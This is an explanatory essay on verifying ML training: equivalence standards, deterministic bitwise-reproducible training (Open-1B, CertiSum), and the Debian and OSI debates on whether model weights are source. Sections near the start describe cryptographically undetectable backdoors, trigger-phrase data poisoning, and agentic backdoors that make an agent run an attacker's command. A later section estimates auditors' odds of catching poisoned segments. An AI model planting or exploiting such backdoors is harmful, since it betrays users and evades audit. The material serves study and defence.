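The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses. If they consist of 100 questions, each worded in 100 ways, they are much weaker evidence than 10,000 unrelated questions. They are no evidence about inputs that the testers could never have drawn. If the testers draw from last year's conversations, and a certain phrase appears in none of them, the results will be the same however the model reacts to that phrase. The limit of 0.03% may be correct for ordinary users even if an attacker who knows the phrase can cause a deviation every time.

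### Backdoors that tests miss

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model's trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible testing will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a check for a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. An applicant who pays the company learns how to alter a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the application contains a valid signature. The model then approves the loan, while treating all other applications normally.

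The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the honest one. The two models pass the same tests even though they aren't functionally equivalent. The method works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption. But someone who examined the model's internal calculations might notice the signature check.

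Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can see all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Undetectability is proved only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The proofs also assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, either about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding a faint pattern in random data.

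Anyone who repeated the training with those random numbers would get the same bits and the same backdoor, so a bitwise match can't rule out this attack. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the person checking the training could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish the tampered weights from untampered ones. But the backdoor requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and companies don't usually build language models this way. The proofs about visible weights are therefore more a reason for caution than evidence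 about current language models.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a language model without controlling its training, by poisoning some of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally, but 100 weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

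Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor more harmful than one that produces gibberish. It made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, and it survived later training on clean data. In the main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the original training data, though the largest model still ran the command occasionally at 0.0005%. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The poisoned models never produced the command in an ordinary test of command-line tasks, so if behavioural equivalence were judged by these tests, they would have counted as the same model as the clean one.

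Retraining with a new seed doesn't remove such a backdoor if the poisoned documents are still in the data. Souly and colleagues trained each version with three seeds, and 250 poisoned documents were reliably enough to implant it. If someone instead added the backdoor by altering the weights after training, a retrained model would lack it. But the retrained model would also differ from the original in so many harmless ways that comparing the two might not expose the tampering.

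Poisoned backdoors are easier to reconstruct than those that use digital signatures. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule, essentially by repeating the attacker's training. But the defender must first obtain those examples, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know a trigger exists.

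### Which standard suits which claim

Suppose a company says it has restored a service after losing its toolchain. Its customers may have written prompts and programs around the old model's answers, so they need functional equivalence within a tolerance. In practice the company has to keep the original weights, because a retrained model would answer differently. It can run those weights on the rebuilt toolchain and compare the outputs with the original ones for a sample of real requests. For some individual GPU kernels, it can use a program like the one Yang and colleagues wrote to establish equivalence for all inputs.

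Restored capability means that people can again train a model as good as the one they lost. Behavioural equivalence is the right standard, with a margin based on how much scores vary across several runs. Functional equivalence would be too strict and could also mislead. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change at all. People with only that copy could run the model but couldn't improve it in the usual way. To show that they have restored the capability, people therefore need to demonstrate training as well as a working model.

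To verify a model's origin, people need bitwise equivalence, and the trainer must not have chosen the random numbers. Behavioural tests can provide weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues used a model's refusals on 50 random prompts to identify which of 75 training runs it came from, and they were right 98% of the time. This worked even after safety training in a different order, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that left those refusals unchanged. A bitwise match establishes which training data people need to search, but not that the data are harmless. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the search would mean finding 250 harmful documents among 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

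## Repeating a training run bit for bit

A bitwise match links a model's weights to its training data, but running the same code on the same data usually produces different weights each time. Most of the differences begin as rounding errors in the last few digits of a sum and grow as training continues.

### Why order changes a sum

Floating point, the usual computer format for fractional numbers, keeps about 16 decimal digits in its 64-bit version. Around 10²⁰ the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect:

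- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the first addition.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first.

GPUs rearrange sums to save time. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one total is left, takes three, because a GPU can do each round of additions at once. Yang and colleagues represent each order as a tree, and explain that a GPU kernel's tree depends on settings such as the number of threads, which programmers normally choose for speed. Different trees can give different totals. The correct total of 0.1, 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 0.1 is 0.2, but adding from left to right gives 0.1, and adding the first pair, the last pair and then the two results gives 0.

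Training rarely involves numbers this far apart, so adding them in a different order usually changes only the last digits of the result. But the order can change even between runs on the same GPU. In some operations, each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which thread finishes first. Rhyner and colleagues note that this is common in the part of training that calculates how to adjust attention. Software may also time several versions of a GPU kernel and keep the fastest, and a small delay can change which version it keeps.

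Training on eight GPUs instead of four also changes the order of addition, because each GPU adds up its own share before the GPUs combine their subtotals. NCCL, the library that combines the subtotals, selects its method according to the number of GPUs, how they are connected and how much data they are sending.

### Fused operations, random numbers and data order

Much of training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. A chip can do this as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as two operations, which round twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact value of 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201. A fused operation subtracts before it rounds and gives 0.0001. Two separate operations round the product to 1.02 first and give 0. Compilers use whichever suits the chip, so the same source can give different results on different hardware.

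Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee the same random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce different sequences from the same seed. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers can also depend on how the threads divide the work.

Ordinary data loaders, the programs that feed text to the GPUs, divide the documents differently when the number of GPUs changes. Each training step then uses different text, which is a much bigger change than a rounding error.

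### Repeatable on one machine, identical on another

People can remove some of these causes with a setting. PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations that vary from run to run with ones that don't, and stops with an error if it has no replacement. According to Yang and colleagues, the mode guarantees the same results only for one release of PyTorch on one platform. Gensyn, the company that trained Open-1B, warns in its documentation that two generations of NVIDIA GPU still give different outputs in this mode.

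Results can also change on the same kind of GPU if the workload is arranged differently. Rhyner and colleagues asked a deterministic 16-bit version of an 8-billion-weight model 32 general-knowledge questions. Repeating a question on its own always gave the same answer. When they sent the questions in groups of four, three answers changed, and when they also split the model across four GPUs, seven changed.

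A claim that training is deterministic may mean only that the same cluster can repeat the run. This helps engineers find bugs, because they can rerun a failed step and see the same failure. But an outsider who wants to check the run on other hardware needs a stricter guarantee.

### How Open-1B fixed every order

Gensyn's researchers released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, in September 2026. They trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. They designed the run so that anyone could repeat any step on one device, even a laptop, and get the same bits. They published the training data, the training code, an audit program and, for every 100 steps, a checkpoint containing the complete state of the run.

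The arithmetic uses RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which follows the same rules on every chip:

| What varies between chips | RepOps's rule |
|---|---|
| The order of additions | Use one fixed order |
| Fused or separate multiplication and addition | Keep them separate |
| Numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple GPUs replace with zero and other chips normally keep | Replace them with zero |
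| Random numbers | Calculate each one from the seed and its position in the sequence, however the threads divide the work |

The rule for numbers near zero follows from the general approach of making every chip behave like the least capable one. Averages can also differ in the last bit between chips, because a CPU performs a true division when dividing by a whole number, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. Open-1B therefore always multiplies by the same reciprocal.

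Repeating the run exactly requires fixing both the arithmetic on each chip and the order in which the cluster adds up gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. Within each machine, the software adds the eight GPUs' gradients in order of GPU number. It then combines the six machines' totals as ((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F). Someone with one device can follow the same order by doing each GPU's work in turn.

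The training data form a single sequence of 4,096-token passages. The seed (42) and the list of data files determine the sequence, regardless of the number of GPUs. With 48 GPUs, GPU 0 takes passages 0, 48, 96 and so on. With eight, it would take passages 0, 8, 16 and so on, but the GPUs together would still use the same passages at each step.

During every step, each GPU hashes its share of the data, weights and gradients, along with the running averages that training uses to set the size of each adjustment. These hashes give auditors something to compare with. An audit works as follows:

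1. The auditor loads a checkpoint from before the chosen step. If the step falls between two checkpoints, they presumably have to replay the steps in between as well.
2. The audit program works out from the seed which passages the step used.
3. It does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, adding the gradients in the cluster's order.
4. It updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

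Each step starts where the previous one ended, so people can check the whole run by dividing the steps among themselves.

### What Open-1B cost to train

The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training. Without hashing, the 48 GPUs processed 217,500 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for ordinary PyTorch on the same machines, so Open-1B's method was 5.2 times slower. On a single machine with eight GPUs, it was 6.8 times slower. Hashing added about six seconds to each step and reduced the speed on 48 GPUs to 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, the same GPUs could have finished in about four days.

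Open-1B had an advantage in the comparison because it did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which are faster than the 16-bit numbers the PyTorch version used. When Donaghy and colleagues used 16-bit numbers for both, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. They chose the 8-bit format to recover some of the lost speed.

Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 31.9 after training on ten times as much text. The 8-bit numbers may also have affected Open-1B's quality, since its training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, gradually moved away from that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. Adding numbers in a fixed order isn't inherently less accurate than adding them in a changing one, so these indirect effects probably explain most of the gap.

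### What an audit costs

An ordinary step in the main part of the run used 4,718,592 tokens. Eight H100s process 42,100 tokens a second, which is about 5,260 for each GPU. If one H100 works alone at that rate, then:

- a step takes 4,718,592 ÷ 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds, or about 15 minutes
- the whole run takes 400 billion ÷ 5,260 ≈ 76 million seconds, or about 2.4 years.

Steps in the last tenth of the run are twice as large and would each take about half an hour. A laptop would be much slower than an H100, but auditors can work in parallel. The checkpoints divide the run into about 810 segments, so 810 people with an H100 each could check everything in roughly two days.

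Replaying a random sample of segments is more likely to catch poisoned documents scattered through a run than ones concentrated in a single segment. If the trainer had secretly added 250 at random points, the number that reliably implanted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an auditor who replayed ten random segments would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. This would take about 11 days on one H100. If all 250 were in one segment, the chance would be only 1.2%. Later clean training can weaken a backdoor, so the trainer might choose a segment near the end, which gives auditors a good reason to start there.

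There is good evidence that people could audit the whole run, but not that anyone has. Donaghy and colleagues don't say how many steps outsiders have audited, but they report checking some themselves. After each of six restarts caused by engineering problems, they compared the hashes of repeated steps with the earlier ones. Rhyner and colleagues note that the Open-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices, although the design should allow it.

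Open-1B's creators call it "fully auditable", which is a weaker claim than it would be for hex0, because a person can read all of hex0 and work out what it does. An auditor of Open-1B can confirm every calculation without reading any of the 400 billion tokens or knowing what any weight is for.

### The source of RepOps

The Open-1B paper describes RepOps as proprietary. Gensyn also includes RepOps in REE, a tool for running models reproducibly. In REE's public repository, Gensyn puts the scripts under an open licence but supplies the reproducible operations as a binary under a proprietary one. If auditors of Open-1B rely on the same kind of binary, it is a seed, like cuBLAS, because they can't read its arithmetic code or rebuild it from source.

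An audit on different hardware still removes a lot of other software from suspicion. Someone who replays a step on an Apple or ARM processor doesn't use `ptxas`, NVIDIA's driver or its firmware, so a fault in one of those would probably cause a mismatch. But a fault in RepOps could affect the original run and the replay in the same way and leave the hashes equal, as a fault in a shared assembler could in diverse double-compiling.

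A second library, written by other people to the same rules, would be a much stronger check. Gensyn's documentation gives some of the rules, such as that RepOps divides sums into blocks of the same size on every GPU. But to match every bit, the other programmers would need the exact order for every operation. Yang and colleagues recovered such details for part of cuBLAS by testing it from outside, so a similar project might work for RepOps.

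Auditors also need the right version of RepOps. A 2026 update to REE changed the bits that one operation produces, and Gensyn advises checking some older results with the older version. If nobody keeps the version that trained Open-1B, future auditors could fail to reproduce a step even with all the data and checkpoints.

### Exact sums

Rhyner and colleagues' method, CertiSum, which appeared in November 2026, gives the same sum whatever the order of the additions, so the order doesn't have to be fixed. It works with MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits for each number. Each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 other numbers.

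If every group has the same power of two, each number is a common unit multiplied by a whole number from 0 to 12. The product of two of these whole numbers is at most 144. The 32-bit format that GPUs use for the totals can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. A GPU can therefore add more than 116,000 of these products without rounding, so the total is the same in any order.

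In practice the groups have different powers of two, so a sum may combine very large and very small multiples and run out of digits sooner. CertiSum checks for this as follows:

1. While converting the numbers to 4 bits, it records the total size of the entries in each row and the size of the largest one.
2. For each sum of products, it multiplies one row's total by the other row's largest entry. If the result is below 2²⁴, no order of addition can cause rounding, and it keeps the GPU's answer.
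3. If that check fails, it can try slower but more precise ones.
4. If those fail too, it recalculates the sum with enough digits to make it exact.

For some calculations, including attention, CertiSum skips the checks and uses exact arithmetic. When several GPUs share a sum, they keep their subtotals exact and round only the final total. In a test on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed at most 24 bits.

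A fixed order wouldn't be enough for this format, because AMD and NVIDIA chips round intermediate results differently. Open-1B avoided this problem in its 8-bit multiplications, since chips add those products as whole numbers.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, using one and then four of each type. The loss at every step and the final weights were identical. With the chip makers' own libraries, the losses differed from the beginning, by as much as 13% on web text and 20% on source code. In a separate test on AMD chips, they changed the number of GPUs or the way the GPUs divided the work every 40 steps. CertiSum's results still matched those from a single GPU, while a version without exact sums diverged immediately after the first change.

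CertiSum added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% for smaller ones, compared with the version without exact sums. These measurements cover only three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, all on AMD chips. On the larger inputs, CertiSum was still as fast as ordinary 16-bit training, and sometimes up to 1.24 times as fast, because 4-bit arithmetic takes so little compute. It slowed down by 16 to 22% when the training text was source code instead of web pages, mostly because it needed more checks and exact recalculations.

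This overhead is much lower than Open-1B's, but the evidence covers far less training. The cross-vendor experiment ran for 200 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 800,000 tokens in total, which is less than a fifth of the tokens in one ordinary Open-1B step. It also started from a model that others had already trained.

An entire model can use exact arithmetic when answering questions. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) converted existing models to whole numbers and replaced functions such as exponentials with lookup tables. The method, which doesn't cover training, gave the same bits for a model with 106 billion weights whether one computer did all the work or three shared it.

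### Deterministic training at production scale

Large companies have made training repeatable on their own clusters with much less loss of speed. Yang and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek made the software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, because cuBLAS can choose a different algorithm when the batch size changes. It also gave each section of the GPU its own subtotal where threads had been adding to a shared total, and added the subtotals in a fixed order. Its matrix multiplication is reportedly at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

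AMD's test doesn't contradict this, even though training the same model gave different bits each time. AMD used its own GPU kernels, and determinism depends on the software and hardware as well as the model's design.

Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, can also repeat a run exactly, according to Rhyner and colleagues' survey of earlier systems. The survey also covers EasyScale, a 2023 system that lets engineers change the number of GPUs during training. The reported costs show how much depends on what has to stay the same:

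| System | What can change without changing the bits | Reported extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing, since the run must use the same setup | 2% |
| EasyScale | The number of GPUs that share out the data | Under 1%, but 236% if the types of GPU also differ |
| CertiSum | The number of GPUs, how they divide the work, and the maker (AMD or NVIDIA) | 11.8 to 60.5% for larger inputs |
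| Open-1B | The type of device, including CPUs and Apple chips | 420 to 580% |

Each figure has a different baseline, and EasyScale's 236% comes from image models, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Still, the overhead gives a company little reason not to make its own runs repeatable. Outside auditors would find this kind of determinism less useful, because they would need the same GPUs in the same arrangement.

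### What a replay proves

If the shared software works correctly, and auditors replay every step and find that all the hashes match, then the published data and code produced the published weights, and nobody trained on undisclosed text or altered the weights partway through. This is a major improvement on open models released with only weights and a recipe, because outsiders can't distinguish a hidden change to those models from rounding differences.

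As with any bitwise match, a replay will reproduce a backdoor that comes from poisoned documents in the published dataset or from specially chosen random numbers. Open-1B's trainers chose the seed themselves, but they chose 42, which is so common among programmers that they probably did not search for a number with a special effect. A seed from an outside party would be more convincing.

Earlier methods for checking training had to accept approximate matches. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate weights and the auditor repeats some of the training steps. The auditor accepts a result that is close enough, because hardware can produce small differences even when the trainer is honest. Donaghy and colleagues object that such methods are only probabilistic and could miss a backdoor that takes very little data. A bitwise check catches even small deliberate changes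 in the steps it covers, but it is also probabilistic if auditors check only a sample of the steps. Proof-of-learning also has the advantage of working with ordinary, fast training.

Exact hashes also make it easier to settle disputes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) propose a method in which an auditor repeats the training and stores hashes of the weights. If the final weights differ from the trainer's, the two sides compare hashes from halfway through. Whether these match shows which half of the run contains the first difference, so each comparison halves the search. For a run as long as Open-1B's, 17 comparisons would find the step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud, Titov and colleagues, 2025) uses RepOps similarly, to settle disagreements between companies that a customer has hired to do the same computation.

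### Frontier models and reinforcement learning

Nobody has reported a cross-hardware replay of a leading model's training. One obstacle is size. Each Open-1B checkpoint needs about 10 bytes per weight, or 16 GB, so 810 of them take about 13 TB. For a model with a trillion weights, each checkpoint in the same format would take 10 TB, and all 810 would take about 8,000 TB. No single GPU could hold the model, so an auditor would have to keep moving parts of it to and from disk or use a cluster.

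Combining gradients in a fixed order may also become slower on large clusters. Open-1B's method took 1.13 times as long as NCCL for this task with two machines and 3.5 times as long with six. The method works best when the number of machines is a power of two, which six is not, so the slowdown may not keep growing this quickly. Donaghy and colleagues didn't test larger clusters.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their grades, is harder to repeat than training on fixed text. If one token changes, the rest of the answer may change, which can change its grade and then the weights. Companies also tend to use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model. The two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the model learns from answers that a slightly different model produced.

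CertiSum could help people repeat a training run bit for bit, because in a test with 32 questions it gave the same answers and probabilities however the GPUs grouped or divided the work. Rhyner and colleagues didn't try it in reinforcement learning, and Open-1B had only ordinary training on text.

Perfectly reproducible arithmetic isn't enough if the model uses outside tools while it trains, because a web search may return something different when the run is repeated. Gensyn's documentation says such results are reproducible only if the application records them and plays back exactly the same output. A company could also record the answers and grades and let auditors replay just the weight updates. The auditors would then know that the updates followed from the records, but they would need another way to check that the records were genuine.

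## Whether trained weights are source or binary

Auditors can replay Open-1B's training because Gensyn published the data and code as well as the weights. Most developers who release a model publish the weights but not the data. People disagree about whether weights released this way are source or only a binary. The answer affects which inputs a rebuild may accept without rebuilding them.

### The argument that weights are a binary

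The Debian developer Ian Jackson argued in 2018 that the source of a trained network is its training data. The reasoning behind this view goes roughly as follows:

1. Source is the form of a program that people write, read and change.
2. Nobody writes weights. Training code computes them from data, much as a compiler computes a binary from source.
3. Nobody can read weights well enough to find out how the developers made the model.
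4. Weights are therefore a binary, and their source is the training data and training code.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they don't quite establish the fourth, because it's possible that neither the weights nor the data are source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, takes this view in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The OSI argues that models acquire abilities during training that nobody programmed, and that even their developers struggle to repeat the training.

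The difficulty of repeating training is weak evidence about whether weights are source or binary. The dated greeting program produces different bits every day but still has source code, and Open-1B's developers made their training repeatable. The OSI's other point is stronger. A programmer who changes a line of C can usually predict the effect, but someone who deletes one document from a training set usually can't, and nobody can read all the training data for a large model.

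Training data is therefore closer to source than weights are, though not as close as C code. People can search the data, remove part of it and train again. One participant in Debian's 2025 discussion of AI models wanted source to be auditable and to show how people had built the software. Training data meets that standard fairly well, while weights contain almost nothing a reader could use.

### The argument that weights are source

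The opposing argument starts from a different definition:

1. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers much free software, defines source as the preferred form for making modifications.
2. People who want to change a model usually fine-tune it. They start from the existing weights and train them a little further on new data.
3. The model's own developers do the same, so they have no better form to work from.
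4. Weights are therefore source.

Russ Allbery made this case in 2018 for GNU Backgammon, which he packaged for Debian. Its neural network learned by playing against itself. As far as he knew, the developers had kept nothing that wasn't in the package, so they would have to change the network the same way any user would, by training it further or starting again.

Fine-tuning covers only some of the changes people might want. It can teach a model a new task, but it can't reliably remove what the model learned from particular documents. Mo Zhou, the Debian developer who started the 2025 debate, asked in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) how anyone would repair a backdoored model by editing its matrices. He planned to build a small example on a Raspberry Pi and invite people to try repairing it.

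People can also change a binary without its source, as Karger and Schell did when they patched Multics. Being able to modify weights makes them source only if nobody has a form they would rather use. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is false for any company that keeps its training data and reuses it for the next model.

### Lost, private and expensive data

Stefano Zacchiroli, co-author of *Reproducible Builds*, reported in April 2025 that the training program and data for GNU Backgammon's model apparently still existed, though the data had seemed lost. He had to ask for them on the project's mailing list, and he received some of the links only by private email. He downloaded everything but couldn't run the code. The first obstacle was that it was written for Python 2, which current versions of Debian no longer include.

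If the data really had disappeared, the weights would be the best form left, so they would count as source under the preferred-form argument. A developer could then turn a binary into source by deleting the data. Few people would call a compiled C program source because its original code had been lost. The participant in the Debian discussion rejected this reasoning for models too, because source should give users more than an equal footing with the developer.

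Medical records are the usual example of data that developers can't lawfully share. The OSI suggests that a hospital could use a detailed description of the records to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. A model trained on that dataset could be just as useful, but it would be a different model and would provide no evidence of whether someone had tampered with the original.

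Medicine is also a field where outsiders may particularly need the data. *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* (Pappacoda, 2025) quotes Arian Ott, a contributor to the debate, on a model that found a previously unknown sign of cancer. Ott says researchers could verify the finding only because they had the underlying dataset.

The third difficulty is the computing time needed for training. In *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?*, Christian (2025) wanted a model for testing llama.cpp, a program that runs language models. He saw no reasonable way for Debian to rebuild one from source, even with free data, because relatively trivial models take dozens of GPU hours to train. He wondered about an exception to the rebuilding rule but doubted that Debian would allow it.

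Weights that are expensive to train are still the output of a build. Camlboot was far slower than an ordinary build of OCaml, but that didn't make the OCaml binary source. The cost of training explains why people prefer to fine-tune, but that cost changes. Pappacoda notes that a project called llm.c has trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in 20 minutes. If cost decided the question, that model's weights could have been source in 2019 and a binary now, which would be odd.

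For someone planning a rebuild, the more important question is whether people can regenerate the weights from the released materials. The weights are a product of the build if people can regenerate them and a seed if they can't, however easy the weights are to fine-tune. In all three cases, an outsider with only the weights could run and adapt the model but could not replace it if the file were lost or no longer trusted.

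### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI had to choose between these arguments when it defined open-source AI. Its board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a process with more than 100 participants from 27 countries. The Open Source Initiative requires developers to release three things:

- the weights
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it
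- "data information", which has to be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information includes a full description of the training data, an explanation of how the developers obtained, labelled and filtered it, and details of where others can get any part that is public or for sale. The OSI adds in its FAQ that developers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on. They may withhold data they can't share, such as personal information.

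The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the main reasons its definition of open-source AI doesn't require developers to release all training data. Patients may agree to the use of their records in training but not to publication. European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works without letting them redistribute those works. Large datasets also contain unnoticed copyrighted material, and the OSI doesn't want one such discovery to end a model's open-source status. The OSI expects that open-source AI would survive only in a tiny niche if the definition required all the data.

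Critics objected at once. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "for a neural network, the training data is the source code", according to FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, proposed applying it unchanged to AI and treating the training data as the source. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that Perens and another critic, Amanda Brock, were still unconvinced a year later.

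Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, objected that the definition doesn't require enough disclosure for the public to reproduce how developers built a system. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom*, the Conservancy's statement of its own aims for AI programming tools, published that month, argued that hardware had become powerful enough to rebuild large language models repeatedly.

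The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, won't call a machine learning application free unless users get all the training data under free terms. But in its 2025 slides for FOSDEM, a free-software conference, the FSF concedes that the non-software parts of such an application have no equivalent of source code. In the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a defender of the OSI's definition took this as agreement on the fundamental point.

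The two organisations still reach different conclusions. The FSF wants users to be able to retrain a model from scratch, whether or not the training data is considered source. It would call a medical model trained on private data nonfree, though it accepts that using one might be ethically excusable. In April 2026, it still listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need, in a statement reported in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

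The OSI has helped write a stricter standard than its own. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding set of labels for AI models. To earn the label "Open Source AI", developers must publish all their training data except where sharing is legally or technically impossible. A higher label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", allows no exceptions. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that the G7 exceptions are narrower than those in its own definition.

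Data information is a weak basis for a rebuild because the definition sets no standard for "substantially equivalent". A good description of the data might let people train a model with similar average scores, but it couldn't lead them to the same weights. It probably wouldn't expose poisoned data either, though the OSI lists checks against poisoning among the benefits of data information. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor could be among billions of others and still fit the description.

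### Debian's unfinished vote

Whether weights count as source affects what Debian may distribute, which it has to decide case by case. Its main collection accepts only works that meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require source. Simon McVittie pointed out that Debian applies these guidelines to everything in the collection, including documentation and game artwork, while many other distributions apply similar rules only to executable code. Those distributions could therefore accept a model that Debian refuses.

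In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed a general resolution, a vote of all Debian's developers. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), the proposal would have barred models from the main collection if their creators hadn't released the original training data and program. Eight Debian developers seconded it. The proposal left open whether Debian could put such models in its separate non-free collection.

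In an appendix to the proposal, Zhou openly predicts that almost no useful existing model could enter the main collection. When the free-software movement began, one programmer could write a major program such as the text editor Emacs and release it freely, but individuals and volunteer groups can't easily train a large model.

Zacchiroli doubted that users would gain any freedom. He argued that they would get the models anyway, probably because free programs would download them automatically, and that Debian's maintainers would have more work and offer worse security. The participant who wanted auditable source raised a different security concern in reply to similar arguments. A company could train its model to favour its own products, and users would find this much harder to detect or remove without the training data.

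Nobody knew how many existing packages the rule would affect. Allbery pointed out that GNU Backgammon's weights had no source under the proposed definition, although the game had been in Debian for more than twenty years. Zhou sketched a program to search the whole archive for files that might contain weights, such as text files with more than 1,000 numbers, so people could check them.

On 8 May 2025 he withdrew the proposal because he thought Debian's developers weren't ready to vote. Hartman withdrew a competing option the same day, before it had enough supporters to appear on the ballot (Hartman 2025, *Withdrawing my option*). Under Debian's constitution, a resolution lapses if its supporters withdraw every option.

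Debian doesn't appear to have voted on models since. In November 2025 Pappacoda, who had seconded Zhou's proposal, said large language models were too big for Debian to retrain but many other models weren't. GPT-2's original dataset was 40 GB, while Debian's largest package was 1 GB. TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training very small models, is about 2 GB.

In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on a General Resolution about AI-assisted contributions, not about models in the archive. An earlier proposal by Thorsten Glaser would have linked the two questions by treating anything a model generates as no freer than the model itself. In February 2026, another participant objected that this would exclude the Linux kernel, the standard Python interpreter and LLVM.

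### What each kind of release lets people rebuild

Donaghy and colleagues divide models into closed, open-weight and open-source ones, and add a fully auditable tier for Open-1B. The G7's labels add a useful distinction between models whose developers publish all the data and those whose developers describe some of it:

| Release | Examples | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | GPT, Claude, Gemini | Send requests to the company's service. They can't keep a copy. |
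| Open weights | Qwen, Kimi, GLM | Run and fine-tune the model, but not regenerate it |
| Weights, code and a description of withheld data | A medical model trained on private records | Train a different model on substitute data |
| Weights, code and data | OLMo, Apertus, Marin | Train a similar model, but not confirm that the data produced the published weights |
| All of these, with exactly repeatable arithmetic | Open-1B | Regenerate the weights bit for bit |

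OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, Apertus from Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre, and Marin from a project that began at Stanford. Donaghy and colleagues say all three released the data and recipe as well as the weights. If the weights were lost, someone with enough computing power could therefore train a comparable model.

A model can also move down this table even if its licence doesn't change. The OSI warns that if developers list web addresses instead of supplying copies, the data can disappear as sites remove pages. F-Droid's apps had the same problem with missing libraries. Rebuilding OLMo in ten years would depend on whether someone had archived the text itself.

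### Training data that another model wrote

Even a complete dataset can contain a seed. Developers often use an existing model, the teacher, to write training examples for a new one, the student. If the dataset includes those examples, people can repeat the student's training, but they can't regenerate the examples without the teacher, its settings and its prompts.

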